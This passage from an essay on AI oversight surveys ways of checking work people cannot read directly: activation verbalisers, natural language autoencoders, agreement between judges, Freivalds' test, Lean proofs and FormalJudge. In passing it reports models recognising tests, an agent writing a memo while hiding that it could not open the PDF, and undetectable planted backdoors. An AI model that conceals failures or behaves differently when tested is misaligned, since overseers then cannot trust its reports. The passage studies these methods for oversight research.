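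The reader may give right answers without learning anything about how the target model thinks. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). On six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as which currency is used in a country named in the text, a reader trained with Pan and colleagues' method answered 64% correctly on average. The same underlying model also scored 64% when given the text instead of the vectors. A high score on those questions was therefore no evidence that the reader had found anything in the vectors beyond what was in the text.

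Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes, so that it learned facts the reader had not. The reader got none of them right. After further training on such biographies, the reader was right about 24% of the time on average. But in another test, they paired a reader that had learned the invented facts with a target that had not, and the reader's answers still matched those facts 27% of the time. A faithful translator would have scored zero, because the target contained none of those facts.

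*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its published code and saved model. Those files may be the problem, because Li and colleagues trained their own version. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists as a difficulty that such readers may not work on vectors unlike those they were trained on.

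*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses broader training to deal with that difficulty. Its oracles also take vectors and a question. They learned from about a million examples, including questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words just before or after a vector. In one test, 20 target models each had a secret word that they would hint at but never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. On facts about made-up people, the oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35%.

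An oracle that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that theirs often answers with little evidence because they did not train it to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles gave answers too vague to disprove and confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for them. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the vectors and bases its answer on that text.

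In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced these problems by using questions that are hard to answer from the nearby text alone. They also gave the oracle vectors from five layers instead of one. The score on their test for invented details, where higher is better, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

### Explanations that another model can reverse

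*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator trained without supplying correct answers to questions. The method uses two additional copies of the target model.

1. The verbaliser takes one vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector.
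3. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close match, and teaches the reconstructor to match more closely.

The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstruction with the simplest possible guess, which is always to produce the average vector:

score = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of the average vector)

The score is 0 if the text is no help and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The two models first learned from summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

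Anthropic has used the tool on its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to find training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence for the tool because the faulty examples can be checked without trusting its explanations.

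The tool's explanations also suggest that models recognise tests without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made the test questions more realistic, and the signs became rarer or stayed about as common. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

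In another experiment, an AI auditor without access to the training data had to find out why a deliberately corrupted model behaved oddly. The tool raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation for a rhyme about a carrot wrongly listed the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Such errors didn't become rarer with more training, even though the reconstruction score kept rising.

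### Translating there and back

The rising score is a reason to be cautious about round-trip translation in general. The manager could have a model translate the English contract back into Georgian, then compare the result with the original letter by letter, which takes no knowledge of the language. If the translator had dropped a clause, that clause would probably be missing from the returned text too. But a faithful translation may also come back in different words, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of an error.

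A translation can also be wrong when the round trip gives a perfect match. If a translator renders *mama* (the Georgian for "father") as "mother" and makes the same mistake in reverse, the original word comes back. A round trip tests whether the English holds enough information to rebuild the Georgian, not whether an English reader would understand it correctly. Using an unrelated translator for the return helps, since a competent one would turn "mother" into *deda* instead of *mama*.

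When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial training on summaries in early experiments, some verbalisers began to write garbled text while their scores went up, which shows that text can carry information without making sense to a reader. To look for a private code in the finished tool, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. A code carried by that meaning could still survive paraphrasing, as in the loan summaries.

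They also deleted one statement at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any particular statement was true.

### Asking a second translator

Suppose the manager asks two translators whether clause 14 renews the contract automatically. Each is wrong with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. Then

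chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

chance that both are right = (1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

On a yes-or-no question, two translators agree if both are right or both are wrong, and disagree otherwise. The table uses an assumed error rate of 10% for each translator. The middle value of *r* is the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of three leading models used as judges.

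| Correlation of errors | How often the two agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | 92% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

With one translator, the odds that the answer is right are 9 to 1. When a second translator agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1 if the two translators' errors are independent, but only to about 14 to 1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The manager could estimate the correlation from clauses whose meaning is already known, but the estimate would be no use if the translators were two copies of one model that had the same reason to hide clause 14 and translated everything else correctly.

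Agreement is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers, because independent mistakes then seldom coincide. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed on it. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter, so it discarded more than half of the right answers. The filter removes guesses that change between attempts, but it can't remove a mistake the oracle makes every time.

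### Planting text with a known meaning

The manager could pay a Georgian lawyer to write some clauses, then mix them into other drafts and see how the translator translates them. The planted clauses should contradict what the manager would expect, because a translator that tells people what they expect will get any clause that matches their expectations right. The invented biographies in Li and colleagues' study worked this way.

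Passing such a test puts only a loose limit on the error rate. A translator that misstates 6% of clauses would translate all 50 planted clauses correctly about one time in 22. A capable model might also recognise the planted clauses and translate them more carefully. People can plant only clauses they are able to write, which is the same weakness as having a person operate the vault.

Planting a fact in a neural network is harder than planting a clause, because training on a fact doesn't guarantee that it will appear in a particular vector. Karvonen and colleagues' models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the made-up people, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. When an oracle misses such a fact, the oracle may be at fault, or the fact may not have been in the vector.

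### Checking a sample

Someone who reads both languages could compare a few clauses with the translation. If the contract has 60 clauses and the translator has misstated one, checking six at random has a 10% chance of finding it. The manager could instead ask for a check of the six most expensive clauses, but would have to choose them from the translation. If the renewal clause had been mistranslated as a rule about where to send letters, the manager would not choose it.

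The nearest equivalent for vectors is to check an explanation's claims about the text the model was reading, which the researchers have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation was right about the subject but included a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring words.

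These findings cover only statements about the text. An overseer usually cares more about what the model is planning or suspects, and Anthropic acknowledges that claims the translator makes up about these are harder to catch. An overseer who trusts the translator about plans and suspicions because it does well on the text is relying on the kind of generalisation that may fail in the vault example.

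### Waiting to see what happens

Researchers can also check some translations against what the model does next. If a vector is translated as a plan to end a line with "rabbit", they can let the model finish the line. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test it did write "rabbit", but a good guesser could have predicted that from the poem's first line, which ended in "grab it". A fair test therefore compares the translator with a model that is given only the text. Bauer and colleagues made this comparison when they asked why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. An oracle given vectors from the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5, better than the text-only model, but only 1.26 when given a single vector.

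Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to compute the matching change to the model's vector. With a large enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. In another case, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions said even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by putting the answer into the model's vectors.

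An overseer can't use predictions about behaviour to confirm a plan that the model never gets a chance to carry out, and if the plan is to steal something, confirmation may come too late. The check also depends on what the overseer observes. In the vault, a reporter that says the diamond is safe will seem right in every later video, because the thief has made sure the videos show a safe diamond. Somebody would have to open the vault and have a jeweller test the stone to find out whether the reporter was honest.

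## Checks that work without reading

An overseer can check the results of some calculations by testing them directly, without reading anything the AI system wrote. The standard example is a method for checking matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

### Freivalds' test

A matrix is a table of numbers. The usual method of multiplying two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers, or a billion if *n* is 1,000. If an AI system returns a matrix *C* as the product, the overseer can check it as follows.

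1. Toss a coin *n* times to make a random list *t* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *t*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *t*.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3. If they differ, *C* is wrong. If they match, go back to step 1 and toss the coin again.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes *n*² multiplications, so each round takes 3*n*², or 3 million in this case. Twenty rounds take 60 million, which is 6% of the number needed to multiply the matrices out.

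For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose *C* has 51 in place of 50. If *t* is (1, 0), steps 2 and 3 both give (19, 43), and the overseer misses the error. If *t* is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so *C* must be wrong.

A wrong *C* passes each round with a probability of at most one half. Let *D* be the true product minus *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *j* and column *k*. Row *j* of *D* multiplied by *t* is then *d* × *t*ₖ plus a remainder that depends only on the other coin tosses. Whatever the remainder is, the total can be zero for only one of the two possible values of *t*ₖ, and the two values are equally likely. The chance of passing all 20 rounds is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

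The overseer must toss the coin after the system has committed to *C*. A system that could predict that *t* would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column and still pass the check.

The overseer needs to read digits for this test, but doesn't need to know what the numbers represent or how the system found *C*. Checking a product of large enough matrices takes fewer operations than computing it, according to a proof OpenAI released in November 2026. The proof is that multiplication takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Until then, it had long seemed possible that somebody would learn to multiply matrices almost as fast as writing down their entries, in which case checking would have saved little.

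### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test has perfect completeness, meaning that a correct product always passes. Its soundness error, the chance that a wrong product passes, is at most one in a million after 20 rounds. In the 1980s, computer scientists extended the idea to interactive proofs, which are conversations between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who can do only quick calculations.

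A verifier can sometimes learn about something they can't perceive this way. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look the same to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is again about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be almost certain that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red.

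Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of any true statement in PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can also settle. The prover has to restate the calculation as algebra in which one error spreads widely, so a random check will probably find it.

### When the verifier is a person

The verifier in this theory never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues worked out which guarantees still hold when the verifier is a person who sometimes does. The person questions a language model about one fixed claim, and an answer counts as evidence only if it passes a check the person carries out.

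Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, which is ½ for a round of Freivalds' test. Let *c* be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so its overall chance of passing is at most

*p* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by *p* after each passed check. If they are willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time, they accept the claim when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. They reject it if a check fails or time runs out first.

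This rule guarantees that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 5%, even if the model adapts its answers to mislead the person. It also guarantees that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds, where *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model answers adequately. More rounds give more protection against false claims, but also make it more likely that a mistake will cause a true one to be rejected.

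Zhang and colleagues used these formulas to compare two ways of checking a product of 20-by-20 matrices, both requiring the same total effort. They wanted to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones.

| Method | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices out once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

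Only the five small checks meet both targets. Four rounds would let through too many wrong products, and six could reject too many right ones. But the researchers assumed how mentally demanding each method is, and the full multiplication also meets both targets if its assumed demand is halved. Small checks are better only when each is easy enough, compared with the full multiplication, to make up for the extra chances to slip and for having less effort available per check.

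Random checks also work badly when an error is confined to one place. Suppose a model draws up a conference schedule that fails one of its 100 requirements. A randomly chosen check finds the failure one time in 100. If the person performs checks correctly 90% of the time, they would need 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20, and the guarantee for a correct schedule would be practically zero by then. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better. Freivalds' test needs so few rounds because one wrong number in *C* affects the result for at least half of all possible lists, whereas a bad clause in a contract would not show up in so many checks.

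The study ran simulations without human participants, in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were right 94% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them and Sonnet had not changed its answer, compared with 51% in all other cases. With two Gemini models, the difference was 7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% of the time, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model.

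On harder questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions better, accepting 37% of the wrong ones and 74% of the right ones. The questioning models didn't use prescribed checks or keep a score, so these results don't test the guarantees. Testing those would require measuring how often people perform such checks correctly, including when a model presents accurate information in a deliberately confusing way.

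### Replacing the reader with a small program

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. In Lean, which most recent AI proofs use, a person or model writes a theorem and a proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. Nobody needs to read the proof, however long or tangled it is.

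Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, does the same for compiled programs. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never touching memory that belongs to other programs. The customer's computer checks the proof against the machine code before running it. Rice's theorem still rules out a general procedure for deciding whether programs obey such rules, but the customer doesn't need one, because the supplier has to find the proof. If somebody alters the machine code on the way, the check fails unless the proof still holds for the altered version. The proof covers only the stated rule, so a version of `delivery_charge` that charged 400 pounds instead of 40 could still pass a check of a memory rule.

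People have to trust the checker instead of the author, and checkers can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, which means its kernel could have accepted a false theorem. One remedy is to run a proof through several checkers. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding all 592 files of OpenAI's Lean proof about matrix multiplication and running the proof through two separate checkers. As with diverse double-compiling, an error would get through only if both checkers missed it.

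The audit also checked for hidden assumptions. Lean lets authors add an axiom, which is a statement it accepts without proof. An author could add an axiom equivalent to the theorem and "prove" the theorem in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof.

### What people had to read in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. According to Xena, Lean code can provide important evidence that a theorem is correct, but people should test AI-written code before relying on it. By mid-November, nobody had systematically tested the code in OpenAI's collection.

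A valid proof can mislead people who misread the theorem. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a warehouse program comes with a proof that stock minus orders never falls below zero. If the author declared both as natural numbers, the theorem is true of every program, even one that sells 500 chairs from a stock of 20. A manager who reads the minus sign as ordinary subtraction makes the same kind of mistake as the reader of *mama*.

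Experts had to rule out a problem of this kind in one of OpenAI's most important results, a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. (The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.) OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. According to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), the committee planned to release the Lean version first and leave 1,147 pages for later.

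A computer could confirm that the formal proof was valid. It was harder to tell whether it proved the theorem that OpenAI had announced, as the committee's members Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. In early November, they were therefore comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found the formal theorem a bit too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's proof passed. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work it built on, a problem that proof checkers don't test for.

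The committee's statement doesn't explain exactly what was missing, but such a theorem could be too weak if it stated only that some theory satisfies the standard axioms. It could then be proved using a much simpler theory, in which particles never interact. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had already proved in Lean that such a simple theory satisfies the axioms, in *Formalization of QFT*.

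The matrix multiplication proof, by contrast, contained more than OpenAI knew. While deriving the exponent, OpenAI's model proved a lower bound on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. This settled a question from the 1970s, but nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the paper, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. The Lean version covered this bound only for a special kind of network, so Go Check Yourself proved the link to ordinary circuits. It also constructed a circuit that does the task, because a theorem that every such circuit must be large would be vacuously true if none existed.

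People also want to understand why a result is true, and they can't learn that from a successful check. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the fast multiplication method that OpenAI published in October.

Reading the definitions becomes harder as formal libraries grow. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two large bodies of Lean code to formalise the conjecture. Agents can produce definitions faster than experts can check what they mean, and other results then build on the unchecked ones. Guu calls this "semantic debt". An update can also change what a definition means while all the proofs that use it still pass. Guu proposes relying again on the judgement of maintainers and expert communities.

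It may also help to have people write the theorem before anyone looks for a proof. When mathematicians used Lean to check a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze, Johan Commelin began by entering its statement (Quanta Magazine, 2021). OpenAI, by contrast, supplied both the formal theorem and its proof, so the committee had to work out afterwards what the theorem meant.

### Formal checks on an agent's behaviour

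In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to apply this kind of checking to AI agents. In their system, a language model turns a user's request into precise conditions and extracts facts from the record of the agent's actions. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions hold, then produces the verdict.

In one example, the user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival if they fly. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total meets the budget condition, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the agent's work fails. A model judging the whole record at once might well have missed the one-day difference.

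FormalJudge also caught an agent that had to summarise a PDF but couldn't open it. The agent wrote a convincing policy memo anyway and didn't mention the problem. Two ordinary model judges rated the agent honest because the memo was coherent. FormalJudge established that a tool had failed, that the agent had still given a substantial answer, and that it hadn't disclosed the failure. From these facts, it concluded that the agent was being deceptive.

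The table shows how often each method gave the right verdict on the work of seven agents. Claude Opus 4.5 did the reading in both cases.

| What the judge had to detect | Claude alone | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 53–72% | 72–84% |
| Breaking the user's requirements | 59–74% | 64–82% |
| Concealing a failure | 61–71% | 90–97% |

With FormalJudge, even a 7-billion-parameter model detected deception by a model ten times its size with more than 90% accuracy. But the reference verdicts for unsafe behaviour and broken requirements came from frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so scores in those two categories partly measure agreement between models. The reference verdicts on concealed failures are more trustworthy, because the researchers broke the agents' tools on purpose.

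It is also unclear how much the formal proof contributes. In the PDF example, the solver combined three facts that were already marked true or false, and a one-line script would have produced the same verdict. Much of the gain may come from asking the model small questions instead of one large one.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which can misstate the user's request or extract the wrong facts. The Paris example contains such a mistake. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formal condition only requires it to start on that day or later. An agent that booked a room from 20 March would pass, even though the user would have no room for the first four nights.

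FormalJudge still depends on a model to read facts that aren't in a structured form such as a price or a date. If the agent's final answer were in a language that the model couldn't read, the model might wrongly report that the agent had disclosed no problem, and the solver would then reason correctly from a false premise.

### Testing by results

An overseer can also test what the system produces without reading the work itself. If the furniture company's website charges trade customers for delivery, somebody who places a few orders will find out without seeing any code. Testing is good at catching mistakes that happen often and show up in something the tester is already watching.

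Testing reveals much less about rare failures. If *n* randomly chosen tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, which could still allow about 300 failures a day on a site with a million daily orders.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker can choose an input that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a backdoor opens only for a secret code of 128 random bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, so trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas running a program shows only how it behaved in those runs. Zhou and colleagues point out this limit for checks written as ordinary scripts.

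Testers can also miss side effects. Someone checking a program's delivery charges could find them all correct and not notice that the program also sends the customer's address to a stranger. Watching the program's network traffic might reveal this, but only if the tester thought to do so and the program misbehaved during the test. Software can also recognise tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running.

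Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2022 that someone who trains a classifier, such as a model that approves loans, can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. Anyone with a secret key can slightly change an application to get the decision they want. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding even one application on which the clean and backdoored models disagree, however cleverly they choose their tests. The proof relies only on standard cryptographic assumptions.

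A perfect test record is therefore no evidence against a backdoor of this kind, because the backdoored model and the clean one would have the same record. For certain simple types of model, the same researchers showed that even a tester who can inspect all the weights can't tell the two apart. This doesn't imply that any existing model has such a backdoor, since somebody would have to plant it deliberately. But a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model.

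### Reading the specification instead

With all these checks, the overseer reads the specification, the statement of what the work is supposed to achieve, instead of the work itself. This helps a lot when the specification is short and clear. For Freivalds' test it is a single line, *C* = *A* × *B*, however large the matrices are. For Yang–Mills theory, several experts had to read the definitions, but a computer could check that the formal proof was valid.

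Overseers care about many properties that nobody can specify in a form a computer could check. A programmer can state precisely that a program must stay within its own memory, but not that it must do nothing its users would object to. Nobody knows how to specify which vectors inside a model amount to a plan to deceive, so a proof cannot rule one out.

No proof checker can help the manager with the Georgian draft either, because Georgian sentences have no formally defined meaning. But the manager could propose a contract with just one Georgian sentence, which binds both companies to the terms on an attached English page. If a trusted publisher of legal forms had such a sentence, the manager could compare it with the contract letter by letter and read the attached page in full. The contract could contain no other Georgian text, since any further clause might override that sentence. A supplier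 who couldn't read English would then be unable to read the terms, as the manager was with the Georgian draft.
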